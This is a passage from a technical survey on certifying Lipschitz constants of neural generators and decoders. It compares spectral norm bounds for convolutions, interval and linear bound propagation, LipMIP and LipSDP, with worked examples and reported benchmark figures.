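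Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the same value from above. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is never smaller than the spectral norm, and ‖AᵀA‖_2 = ‖A‖_2². So replacing A by AᵀA t times and taking the 2^t-th root of the final Frobenius norm gives an upper bound after any number of steps. For a matrix of rank 64, the bound is at most 3.3% too high after six steps. On the first layer of the worked network, whose spectral norm is √10 ≈ 3.1623, the two methods converge from opposite sides.

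| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.449 | 3.464 |
| 1 | 3.113 | 3.193 |
| 2 | 3.160 | 3.163 |

Started from (1, −1), power iteration would remain at √2 for ever, since that vector is orthogonal to the direction the layer stretches most.

Applying an exact method to a convolution requires smaller matrices. Sedghi, Gupta and Long found them for circular convolutions, which wrap around the edges of the image. A Fourier transform splits the matrix of such a layer into one small matrix per spatial frequency, with a row for each output map and a column for each input map. The layer's norm is the largest singular value among these matrices. For a 32-by-32 grid with 64 input maps and 64 output maps, there are 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64.

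Most image networks pad the edges with zeros instead, and the circular norm need not be an upper bound for them. For a row of three pixels and the kernel (−1, 1, −1), the norm is 2 with wrapping but 1 + √2, or about 2.41, with zero padding. Computing the circular norm on a larger grid, with a margin that the kernel cannot reach across, gives a valid upper bound, which is 2.62 for five positions in this example. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) proves this for convolutions that process each map separately. The argument also holds when maps mix, because restricting a circular convolution to part of the grid can't raise its norm. In *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024), Delattre and colleagues instead prove a theorem that derives a bound for zero padding from the bound for circular padding.

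Another family of bounds does not depend on the grid. Each Fourier matrix is a sum of the kernel's h·w slices, one for each position in the kernel, each multiplied by a complex number of modulus 1, which is why a factor of √(hw) appears. Singla and Feizi reshape the kernel into a matrix in four ways, take the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiply it by √(hw). They proved the bound for circular convolutions, and Yi extended it to zero padding in 2022.

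Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, replace the reshaped matrices with the norm of the four-dimensional kernel K itself. This norm, ‖K‖_σ, is the largest value K can give when multiplied along its four dimensions by complex vectors of length 1. They prove that

‖K‖_σ ≤ ‖T‖_2 ≤ √(hw)·‖K‖_σ.

The upper bound is at most √(hw) times the true norm for an h-by-w kernel, or 3 times for a 3-by-3 kernel, and it never exceeds Singla and Feizi's bound. For random kernels, it was 1% to 13% above the reference norm, while Singla and Feizi's was 1.6 to 2.6 times that norm. On the layers of a trained ResNet18, an image classifier, the largest ratios to the reference norm were 1.8 for this bound and 3.5 for Singla and Feizi's.

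The theorem guarantees an upper bound, but the usual method of computing ‖K‖_σ doesn't guarantee the correct value. Grishina and colleagues use a higher-order power method, which improves one vector at a time and can stop below the maximum, so they recommend several restarts. Singla and Feizi's reshaped matrices give a looser bound that is easier to certify. For 64 input and 64 output maps and a 3-by-3 kernel, two of the four matrices are only 192 by 192, small enough for a full decomposition or for Gram iteration.

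A certificate needs each norm only once, after training, so the memory and time that make Gram iteration awkward as a training penalty matter less. An excess of 10% in each of four layers raises the product by 46%. That is small beside the misalignment error in Scaman and Virmaux's measurements, so better layer norms alone will not make the product bound tight. (Semidefinite programs can bound several layers jointly, at a much higher cost.)

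### Transposition, stride and padding

A generator uses transposed convolutions, and a matrix and its transpose have the same nonzero singular values. Any bound on the 2→2 norm of a convolution therefore also applies to the transposed convolution with the same kernel, stride and padding. For other norms, transposition changes which norm of the original convolution one needs to bound. For example, the 1→1 norm of the transposed convolution is the ∞→∞ norm of the original.

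The simplest way to handle stride is to ignore it. A convolution with stride 2 computes the ordinary convolution and keeps every second row and column of the result. Discarding outputs can't raise the norm, so the stride-1 bound remains valid but becomes looser. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* suggests a correction that assumes every output position contributes equally, which in two dimensions would divide the norm by the stride. The paper describes this correction as an educated guess, so a certificate can't rely on it.

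Grishina and colleagues prove a bound for strided convolutions by regrouping the weights, so that a convolution with stride s becomes a stride-1 convolution with s² times as many input maps and a kernel of ⌈h/s⌉ by ⌈w/s⌉. For a 4-by-4 kernel with stride 2, this reduces the factor from √(hw) = 4 to 2. If the stride equals the kernel size, the patches don't overlap, the factor is 1 and the bound is exact. Padding in a transposed convolution crops the edges of the output, which only removes rows from the convolution's matrix, so the upper bound still holds.

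The 1→1 norm is even easier to compute. Each column of a transposed convolution's matrix holds the weights that one input value spreads over a patch of the image, so the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights for any input map. Computing it takes no iteration, and the calculation doesn't depend on stride. If the edges clip every patch, the sum is still an upper bound. A chain of these norms bounds L^(1,1), and multiplying by k turns it into a bound on L^(∞,1). For the smallest MNIST decoder, this conversion factor is 20, compared with √(kn), about 125, for the ℓ2 chain. But absolute sums ignore all cancellation between weights. For Grishina and colleagues' random 3-by-3 kernels with 64 maps, the spectral norm is about 49 and a typical column sum is about 460. A single such layer therefore loosens the bound by a factor of about 9, which outweighs the factor of about 6 gained in the conversion.

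### Batch normalisation

DCGAN generators commonly place batch normalisation after their convolutions. During training, it subtracts each feature map's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift. The image generated from a latent vector z then also depends on the other latent vectors in the batch, so the generator is not a function of z alone and its Lipschitz constant is undefined.

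At inference, batch normalization uses stored averages instead of batch statistics. It multiplies each feature map by the fixed number γ/√(v + c), where v is the stored variance and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and then adds a fixed shift. It is therefore an affine map with a diagonal matrix.

Absorbing these factors into the kernel before computing its norm can give a tighter bound than multiplying the product bound by the largest factor. Suppose a layer has two output maps whose parts of the matrix have norms 10 and 1, and normalisation multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 1. Multiplying the separate norms gives a bound of at least 10 × 1 = 10. After absorption, both parts have norm 1, and the norm of the whole matrix is at most √2. Normalisation tends to shrink the maps that vary most, so this improvement should be common.

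Normalisation also complicates training, because it could undo a penalty on the convolution's norm by restoring the scale. Grishina and colleagues checked this on ResNet18 and found that their penalty still reduced the norm of each convolution combined with the normalisation after it.

### Can training keep the product small?

One can fix the layer norms in advance instead of accepting whatever training produces. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the most common design composes layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A single scale factor at the end can then set the constant of the whole network to any chosen value.

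Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Training code normally estimates that value by power iteration, so the normalised layer may have a norm slightly above 1, and certification requires an upper bound on each layer's final norm. Even if every norm is exactly 1, the layers can be misaligned, which makes the network's true Lipschitz constant much smaller than the product bound of 1.

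Orthogonal layers avoid this because a matrix W with WᵀW = I preserves the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues survey several ways of producing such matrices. The Cayley transform, for example, turns any skew-symmetric matrix B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, while Björck's iteration moves a given matrix step by step towards an orthogonal one. ReLUs would still shorten vectors, so these networks often use GroupSort, an activation function that preserves length because it only sorts values within small groups. If every layer and activation preserves length, the Jacobian does too, so L^(2,2) is exactly 1 on every region and layer norms alone give the true ℓ2 constant. A bound on L^(∞,1) still needs the conversion factor √(kn).

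Generators suit this construction in one respect, because a matrix can preserve all lengths only if it has at least as many rows as columns, and most of a generator's layers have more outputs than inputs. A transposed convolution with stride s returns s² times as many values per map as it receives, so it can preserve lengths only if the number of maps falls by at most a factor of s². When the output patches don't overlap, the layer preserves lengths if the small matrix that maps the values at one input position to their patch has orthonormal columns. Overlapping patches add conditions that link neighbouring positions. The last layer often can't preserve all lengths. If it turns 64 maps into 3 colour channels with stride 2, it returns 12 numbers for every 64 it receives, so it loses some directions. This layer can still have norm 1, but the generator as a whole no longer preserves lengths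 automatically.

A softer approach is to add a term to the training objective that penalizes departures from orthogonality, as Grishina and colleagues do for a classifier. This makes the norms smaller or more even but does not set them to exact values, so one has to measure them after training.

Barrett and colleagues trained Lipschitz-constrained VAEs in 2022, using GroupSort and a fixed variance for the latent noise. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the closest competitor, CIVET, a training method that doesn't constrain layer norms. CIVET bounds the means and variances that the encoder can return for a set of perturbed input images. It then chooses a latent box that contains at least 1 − δ of the probability under each of the resulting latent distributions. It bounds the decoder's worst reconstruction error over that box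 and trains the encoder and decoder to reduce the bound. The loss combines the bounds for three such boxes, with δ set to 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods by mean squared reconstruction error, for input perturbations of a given size per pixel. The certified bound holds with probability at least 95%.

| Data and perturbation | Unperturbed error, Lipschitz VAE | Unperturbed error, CIVET | Certified error, Lipschitz VAE | Certified error, CIVET |
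|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0038 | 0.0253 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0064 | 0.0043 | 0.0486 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0112 | 0.0062 | 0.0267 | 0.0153 |

CIVET is clearly better on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST the certified errors are close and the Lipschitz VAE's is lower at the larger perturbation. The comparison somewhat favours CIVET, both because the verifier relies on the same interval arithmetic that CIVET optimises during training and because the convolutional Lipschitz VAE used for CIFAR-10 is Xu and colleagues' own extension. Barrett and colleagues had reported results only for fully connected MNIST networks. But CIVET's advantage doesn't come only from the verifier, since its errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were also about half those of the Lipschitz VAE under two attacks that search for damaging perturbations.

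CIVET took 296 minutes to train in that setting, against 73 for the Lipschitz VAE and 45 for ordinary training. With one latent box instead of three, it took 86 minutes and still had the lower certified error, 0.0219. But its certificate limits the reconstruction error over a whole box, not the ratio between the size of a latent step and the change it causes. Two very close latent vectors could still produce images as far apart as the box's error bound allows.

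### What a small constant costs

As the first section noted, a generator can rarely produce outputs between two separate families of images only if its Lipschitz constant is large. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a deterministic generator with a standard Gaussian latent vector and a global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L.

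The argument uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of latent vectors has probability 1/2, the set of points within distance r of it has probability at least Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose two families of images are a distance d apart and half the latent probability maps to the first. A latent vector closer than d/L to that half cannot map to the second family, because the image would have to change faster than the generator's Lipschitz constant L allows. Therefore, at least a fraction Φ(d/L) − 1/2 of the generated images belong to neither family.

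The theorem also covers generators that divide the probability differently. Error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. For two equally common families, this distance is at least Φ(d/(2L)) − 1/2. If d is 5 and L is 1, the bound is 0.494, close to the distance of 0.5 for a generator that produces only one family. An error below 0.05 requires L to be at least about 4d, or 20 in this case. Neither the latent dimension nor the number of pixels appears in the formula, though distances between images tend to grow with the number of pixels.

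For a mixture of two equally common Gaussian clouds with standard deviation s and centres a distance D apart, an exact match requires

L ≥ s·exp(D²/(8s²)).

With s = 1, this is 7.4 for D = 4 and about 3,000 for D = 8. Matching such clouds exactly also requires at least as many latent coordinates as pixels. An image generator with k = 20 has too few, so the total variation bound is more relevant here.

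Salmona and colleagues trained VAEs and GANs on two one-dimensional Gaussian clouds. The VAEs produced many values between the clouds, while the GANs reached larger Lipschitz constants but missed parts of the data. With spectral normalisation on the generator, the GAN produced only one of the clouds. When the researchers instead set target constants of 5, 15 and 25, the GAN recovered both clouds at the larger values, but training became less stable. A VAE trained on MNIST's threes and sevens also interpolated between the two digits, though the effect was milder than on well-separated clouds.

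It is unclear how much this matters for photographs, because Salmona and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural images form separate groups. They suggest that the success of GANs on face datasets may be a sign that those data do not form separate groups. Models can also avoid the theorem's assumptions by using a latent distribution with several clusters, combining several generators, or rejecting samples from places where the Jacobian is large. Diffusion models apply one network many times, so the whole process can have a large Lipschitz constant even if each pass has a modest one.

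The theorem also limits only the global Lipschitz constant, so the local constant can still be small. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* analyses an idealised case with one latent coordinate z and two equally common images, a and −a. The best decoder is a·tanh(z/ℓ), which has a transition of width ℓ between two nearly flat domains. The width depends on R, which grows with the squared distance between the images and falls with stronger regularisation. For large R, ℓ is roughly 1/(2 ln R), so the transition narrows slowly as R grows.

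At R = 100, the paper's equations give a slope of roughly 13 times the length of a in the middle of the transition, and less than a hundred-millionth of that length at the centre of either domain. Real decoders must also represent variation within each family, so their domains will not be this flat. But a small box around an encoded image can still have a far smaller Lipschitz constant than the generator as a whole, and a method can exploit this only if it determines how the units behave inside the box.

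## What do interval and linear bound propagation give on a generator?

Bound propagation starts from a box of latent vectors and computes, for each layer, a set containing every value the layer can take on that box. These sets show which units stay on or off throughout the box, which the product of layer norms does not take into account. A second pass, from the outputs back to the latent vector, then bounds the derivatives. The methods below differ mainly in how much information they keep about the relations between coordinates.

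### Fast-Lip

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lip in a 2018 paper on the certified robustness of ReLU classifiers. Jordan and Dimakis describe it as interval arithmetic, which replaces each true set of values with a hyperbox. For an affine layer x ↦ Wx + b, interval arithmetic maps a box with centre c and half-widths r to one with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the worked network, the latent box has centre (1, 0.5) and half-widths (0.5, 0.5). The first layer gives centre (1.5, 0.5, −7) and half-widths (1, 1, 2). These are the ranges from the first section, where the first unit is always on, the second is unstable and the third is always off.

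The backward pass uses this classification to bound the derivative of an output with respect to an input. In a network with one hidden layer, that derivative is a sum over hidden units, and each unit contributes the product of its two weights and its slope. Luo and colleagues explain that Fast-Lip sums the products for the always-on units to get a fixed number C and drops those for the always-off units. It then sums the negative products for the unstable units to get L and the positive ones to get U, so the derivative lies between C + L and C + U.

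For the first output of the worked network, the always-on unit contributes 1 to both derivatives. The unstable unit contributes between 0 and 1 to the derivative with respect to z1, and between −1 and 0 to the derivative with respect to z2. The first row of the Jacobian therefore has entries in [1, 2] and [0, 1], and its ℓ1 norm is at most 3. The second row has the same two intervals in the opposite order. Adding the two row bounds gives an upper bound of 6 on L^(∞,1), whose true value on the box is 4.

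The excess comes from the slope d of the unstable unit, which appears in both entries of the first row, (1 + d, 1 − d). These entries always add up to 2, but the intervals allow d to be 1 in one entry and 0 in the other.

In a deeper network, Fast-Lip repeats the backward step at every layer. An always-on unit passes its interval on unchanged, an always-off unit replaces it with zero, and an unstable unit extends it to include zero. On Jordan and Dimakis's digit classifiers, Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds and gave a bound 63% too high, while the product of layer norms was 213% too high. On their synthetic task, Fast-Lip's bound was 388% too high and the product bound was 997% too high.

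### How intervals lose the links between coordinates

After a single affine layer, the interval for each coordinate is exact, but the box formed by these intervals can contain combinations of values that no input produces. In the worked network, the pairs (z1 + z2, z1 − z2) fill a tilted square of area 2, while the box formed by their ranges has area 4. This box contains (2.5, 1.5), which would require z1 = 2, a value outside the latent box.

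Interval propagation bounds each coordinate separately, so the next affine layer treats pairs of values that cannot occur together as possible. For example, applying the matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 twice returns every vector unchanged, but interval arithmetic multiplies the half-widths of a square box by √2 each time. After ten such layers the box is 32 times too wide, even though no unit is unstable.

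This matters a great deal if we use the dual form directly and let the output-side vector u range over the whole cube. In the worked network, the entries that reach the three hidden units are u1 + u2, u1 − u2 and u1 + u2, each with the interval [−2, 2]. The third unit is off, so its interval becomes zero. The second unit's slope may be 1, so its interval stays at [−2, 2]. The transposed first layer adds the two remaining entries to get one latent coordinate and subtracts them to get the other, so both coordinates get the interval [−4, 4] and the bound is 8. Reaching 8 would require u1 + u2 and u1 − u2 both to have absolute value 2, which no u in the cube allows.

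If the smallest MNIST decoder, with hidden layers of 200 and 400 units, had independent Gaussian weights and every unit were on, the interval for one latent coordinate of Jᵀu would be about 180 times too wide. The two hidden layers would multiply the width by about √(2·400/π) ≈ 16 and √(2·200/π) ≈ 11. Trained weights are not independent, so this only indicates the likely order of magnitude.

Intervals on the Jacobian's entries avoid this loss because each row starts from a known row of the last weight matrix. As long as every unit is stable, the intervals have zero width and the Jacobian is exact. Adding the row norms still treats each pixel as if it could have its own latent step, but in a linear generator with 20 latent coordinates this loosens the bound by at most a factor of 6.3. The method needs a separate backward calculation for every pixel.

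### From intervals to linear bounds

RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) improves on Fast-Lip by keeping some of the links between layers. Let a be the derivative of an output with respect to the value of an unstable hidden unit, whose slope d is between 0 and 1. If a is known to be positive, the product a·d lies between 0 and a. RecurJac can then replace a with its formula in terms of later layers and continue, so terms can cancel. If a may have either sign, RecurJac keeps only the interval. According to Shi and colleagues, it keeps only the interval in most layers even when the unit's slope is known.

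Shi and colleagues replace these intervals with linear bounds. They extend the network's computation graph with a second graph that computes the norm of the Clarke Jacobian, working from the last layer back to the input. The slopes the second graph may use depend on whether each unit in the original graph is on, off or unstable. The method then bounds the norm by a linear function of the Jacobian's entries and substitutes the chain rule one layer at a time until it reaches the last weight matrix, whose entries are known.

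The method needs a linear bound in two places. For the absolute value of an entry known to lie in [L, U], it uses the straight line joining the values at the two ends. For the product a·d at an unstable unit, the exact upper limit is max(a, 0) and the exact lower limit is min(a, 0). If a lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the method uses

L(U − a)/(U − L) ≤ a·d ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L).

For example, if a is between −1.5 and 1.5, the bounds are a/2 − 0.75 and a/2 + 0.75. They are 1.5 apart, while RecurJac's constant bounds of −1.5 and 1.5 are 3 apart. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of linear bounds is tighter for a single unit. The construction also works with activations other than ReLU if their slopes have a known range.

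On the worked network, the linear method recovers the cancellation that Fast-Lip misses. Both entries of the first row are known to be non-negative, so the row's ℓ1 norm is their sum. By the chain rule, the three hidden units have coefficients 2, 0 and 4 in that sum. The unstable unit's slope doesn't matter because its coefficient is 0, and the third unit is off, so the norm is exactly 2. The second row's norm is also 2, so the method finds the true L^(∞,∞) of 2. Adding the two norms gives the true L^(∞,1) of 4.

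### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, Shi and colleagues use branch and bound to split the problem into cases. They pick an unstable unit, bound the norm separately with the unit on and with it off, and take the larger result as the overall bound. The algorithm keeps a pool of cases and splits the ones with the loosest bounds until time runs out or no unstable units remain. It chooses units by a score that combines the gap between the two linear bounds with the unit's coefficient in the norm.

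Splitting the unstable unit in the worked network makes even Fast-Lip exact. The Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) when the unit is on, and two rows of (1, 1) when it is off, so the row norms add up to 4 in either case. But splitting does not help the interval calculation that starts from the cube of vectors u. When the unit is on, that calculation still treats u1 + u2 and u1 − u2 as independent, so the bound is still 8.

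When Shi and colleagues split one unit's input range, they leave the ranges of all other units unchanged. Some of the resulting cases can therefore combine settings that no input produces together, so the final bound can stay above the true constant even when nothing is left to split. This probably explains a small gap on one four-layer network, where branch and bound stopped after 16 seconds, well before its 60-second limit, with a bound of 12.36 against an exact value of 12.32.

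### Bounds and times on classifiers

Shi and colleagues ran all their image experiments on classifiers. They also varied the radius of the input box on a small synthetic task with 16 inputs and 10 classes. The following values are bounds on L^(∞,∞) for a three-layer network with 64 units in each hidden layer.

| Box radius | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | With branch and bound | Exact value |
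|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.02 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 33.02 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 | 15.71 |
| 0.1 | 33.02 | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 | not found |
| 0.2 | 33.02 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 | not found |

Bound propagation is exact or nearly exact on the small boxes, where few units are likely to be unstable. At radius 0.2, however, RecurJac and the linear method both give looser bounds than the product of layer norms. All these bounds are valid, so one can always take the smallest.

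Depth has a similar effect. On a network with eight layers of width 32, the product bound was 181, RecurJac's bound was 195 and the linear method's was 36. With only two layers, RecurJac's bound of 15.45 was slightly better than the linear method's 16.00 (the exact value was 15.42). The best relaxation for each unit therefore does not guarantee the best final bound.

The image tests covered a small fully connected network and several convolutional ones. The values in the next table are averages over 100 test images, and the times are for the linear method without branch and bound.

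| Classifier | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutions | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutions | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
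| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutions | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The fully connected network has 20 units in each hidden layer. The MNIST convolutional network has 8 filters in each convolution and nearly 9,000 hidden units. A minute of branch and bound lowered the bound from 688 to 397 for the fully connected network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the convolutional one. Each split fixes the state of one unit, so the splits made in a minute have little effect when thousands of units may be unstable.

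The exact Lipschitz constants of the image classifiers are unknown, so we can use these figures to rank the methods but not to tell how loose the best one is. The bound rises from 18,638 to over a million when two convolutions are added to the CIFAR-10 network. This suggests that looseness grows quickly with depth, although the true constant may also have grown. Shi and colleagues say that networks with tens of convolutional layers are still difficult for their method.

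The magnitudes also don't apply to generators, because each row norm sums absolute derivatives over all inputs. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs, while the smallest decoder has only 20.

Bounds on individual Jacobian entries can establish the sign of a derivative, which a bound on the Jacobian's norm cannot. On a network that predicts income level, Shi and colleagues varied one feature at a time over its full range and checked the sign of the corresponding derivative. They proved that the predicted confidence in a high income rises with weekly working hours for 98% of the examples tested, while RecurJac proved this for 95%. On a generator, the same check could prove that increasing a latent coordinate never darkens a given pixel.

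### From 10 rows to 784 or 3,072

The linear method bounds each row of the Jacobian separately and takes the largest result. The classifiers above have one row per class, which means 10 rows for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for TinyImageNet. A generator has 784 rows for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

The rows can share the forward pass, and a GPU can process many of them at once, but the backward calculation grows with the number of rows and also needs bounds on intermediate derivatives. For the smallest decoder, the derivatives of 784 pixels with respect to the 200 units of the first hidden layer have 156,800 entries, compared with 2,000 for a classifier with 10 outputs and a layer of the same width. For the CIFAR-10 DCGAN, the derivatives with respect to the first 256 maps of 4 by 4 values have about 12.6 million entries. The method needs bounds only on the entries that belong to unstable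 units, so a small latent box reduces the work.

If running time grew in proportion to the number of rows, the 8 seconds for the MNIST convolutional network would become about 11 minutes with 784 outputs, and the 11 seconds for the smaller CIFAR-10 network would become nearly an hour with 3,072. These estimates are crude because a generator has few inputs and many outputs, the reverse of a classifier. Row-by-row bounds are probably slow but possible for one latent box, and impractical for many boxes that each need thousands of splits.

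A generator's final activation may help tighten these bounds. A sigmoid multiplies each row of the Jacobian by the slope at that row's pixel. If the input to a pixel's sigmoid stays below −5 throughout the latent box, the slope is less than 0.007 and the row nearly vanishes. The dark background of an MNIST digit may contain many such pixels. The product of layer norms uses the sigmoid's largest slope, 1/4, for every pixel.

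### Measuring the output in ℓ1

For L^(∞,1), we have to add the row bounds, and the sum can be far too large when pixels change fastest at different latent points or for different latent steps. Branch and bound can remove the error from different points if it adds the rows within each case before taking the largest case, and if it discards on-off patterns that no latent vector produces. Splitting the latent box does this more directly, because it recomputes the ranges of all units on each smaller box. But halving each of 20 latent coordinates once produces about a million boxes. Splitting cannot remove the error from different latent steps, which remains even when the generator is linear.

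Alternatively, one could apply the linear method to Jᵀu with u ranging over the whole cube, so that a single backward calculation covers all pixels. Shi and colleagues did not design their method for this. They explain that linear bound propagation suits the ℓ∞ norm because it bounds each quantity separately, and warn that the results could be significantly looser for other norms.

In the ℓ1 case, replacing u with −u reverses the sign of Jᵀu, so each of its coordinates has a symmetric range [−m, m]. On such a range, the linear upper bound on the absolute value is the constant m. The final step therefore adds up the largest absolute value of each coordinate without accounting for how the coordinates depend on one another. In the worked network, the linear bounds limit each of the two coordinates of Jᵀu to [−3, 3], which gives a total of 6.

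| Method on the worked network | Bound on L^(∞,1) | After splitting the unstable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on Jᵀu | 8 | 8 |
| Linear bounds on Jᵀu | 6 | 4 |
| Intervals on the Jacobian's entries, rows added | 6 | 4 |
| Linear bounds on each row, rows added | 4 | 4 |

The last method is exact here because both pixels change fastest for the same step, (1, 1). On the two-pixel linear generator from the second section, adding the rows and putting linear bounds on Jᵀu both give 4 instead of 2. For any linear generator, both methods add the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries, one row by row and the other column by column.

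### LipMIP, the exact method

LipMIP, the mixed-integer programme behind the exact values that Jordan and Dimakis report, avoids these losses by keeping every relation between the forward and backward passes. A mixed-integer programme maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here a binary variable a records whether a unit is on. In the backward pass, the unit multiplies an incoming derivative x by a. If l ≤ x ≤ u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, four inequalities force the product y to be x when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0:

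x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a) and l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a.

The limits l and u come from the same interval arithmetic that Fast-Lip uses. Additional binary variables encode the absolute values in the final norm. Letting all binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives the linear-programming relaxation mentioned in the second section. Its bounds were somewhat tighter than Fast-Lip's on both the digits and the synthetic task.

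LipMIP also covers networks with many outputs. It treats the vector u as additional variables and searches over u and the input together. This works whenever linear inequalities, possibly with integer variables, can describe the allowed set of u, which includes the cube for the ℓ1 output norm but not the round ball for ℓ2. In principle, LipMIP can therefore compute L^(∞,1) of a ReLU generator exactly, without adding up values for separate pixels. A final sigmoid or tanh would need a separate bound, given by its largest slope.

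Jordan and Dimakis tested a many-output version on classifiers with 8 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 units and 100 outputs. Solving a separate problem for each competing class took 98 seconds on average, while a joint search over all the classes took about 6. The joint value was nearly five times as large (350 against 72). This does not show that the joint encoding is loose, because the paper's formula for the separate runs takes the smallest of the class-by-class constants, while the joint search is for the largest.

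LipMIP's running time depends strongly on the size of the input box. On the 64-unit synthetic network in Shi and colleagues' experiments, it took 8 seconds at radius 0.01 and 404 seconds at radius 0.05, and at radius 0.1 it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Stopping LipMIP early gives a valid upper bound, but that bound may not be useful. After 1,000 seconds it was 103, three times the product of layer norms. On MNIST, LipMIP did not finish within two minutes even for the fully connected network with 20 units per hidden layer, and it returned no bound for the convolutional network.

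The smallest decoder has 600 hidden units and 784 output variables, which is far beyond these sizes unless the latent box is so small that nearly every unit is stable. Even then, the programme has to compute the ∞→1 norm of a fixed matrix, which is manageable for 20 latent coordinates but may not be for the DCGAN's 100.

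## Can semidefinite programming reach the size of a generator?

Semidefinite programming keeps fewer relations between the layers than LipMIP, but it still treats all layers together, and its problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. A semidefinite programme minimises a linear function of some variables while requiring that a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on those variables, has no positive eigenvalue. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which uses such a programme to bound the global ℓ2 constant, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds available with a polynomial-time guarantee.

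### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Take two latent vectors that differ by v. Let s_i be the resulting change in the value that enters hidden unit i, and t_i the change in the value that leaves it. A ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so t_i lies between 0 and s_i. Fazlyab and colleagues call this slope restriction, and one quadratic inequality expresses it:

t_i·(s_i − t_i) ≥ 0.

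It holds for every pair of inputs, whether the unit is on, off or switches between them. Tanh and sigmoid satisfy it too.

In a network with one hidden layer, f(z) = W_2·ReLU(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2, changing the input by v changes the inputs to the hidden units by s = W_1 v. If the outputs of those units change by t, the network's output changes by W_2 t. The aim is to prove that ‖W_2 t‖₂² ≤ ρ‖v‖₂² for every v and t that satisfy the slope inequalities, which makes √ρ a certified upper bound on the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

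To use the slope inequalities, choose a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each unit, collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix T, and require

‖W_2 t‖² − ρ‖v‖² + 2tᵀT(W_1 v − t) ≤ 0 for all v and t.

The last term is the sum of 2λ_i·t_i·(s_i − t_i), which is never negative for changes that the network can produce. So if the whole expression is at most zero, ‖W_2 t‖² − ρ‖v‖² must be at most zero as well. The expression is a quadratic form in v and t together, and such a form is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The condition therefore becomes

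M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI, W_1ᵀT ; TW_1, W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and ⪯ 0 means "has no positive eigenvalue". Both ρ and the multipliers enter M linearly, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite programme.

In the worked network, the multipliers 6, 2 and 3 satisfy the condition with ρ = 36, which gives a bound of 6. No smaller ρ works, because with all three units on, the step v = (1, 1) changes the outputs by (6, 6), whose squared length of 72 is 36 times that of v. The bound equals the exact ℓ2 constant over all inputs, as SeqLip's did. SeqLip had to check all eight on-off patterns, whereas the semidefinite programme uses only one multiplier per unit.

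### How tight is LipSDP?

LipSDP lets each unit take any slope from 0 to 1, even if no single input could produce all those slopes together. This includes the case where every slope is 1, so its bound is never below the norm of the product W_K·…·W_1.

For ReLU networks, the norm of the product of the weight matrices need not be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is just x, with constant 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2, and LipSDP also returns 2. Fazlyab and colleagues treated this norm as a lower bound on the true constant, and concluded that LipSDP is nearly exact because its bounds were close to the norm on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers. Their experiment shows that LipSDP came close to the smallest value it could return, which may still be well above the true constant.

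A later comparison is less favourable. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) ran LipSDP on classifiers that separate the digits 1 and 7. On one classifier, the LipSDP bound was at least 356% above their sampled estimate. The relaxation may not explain the whole gap, because sampling gives a lower bound and the samples came from a bounded region, while LipSDP covers all inputs.

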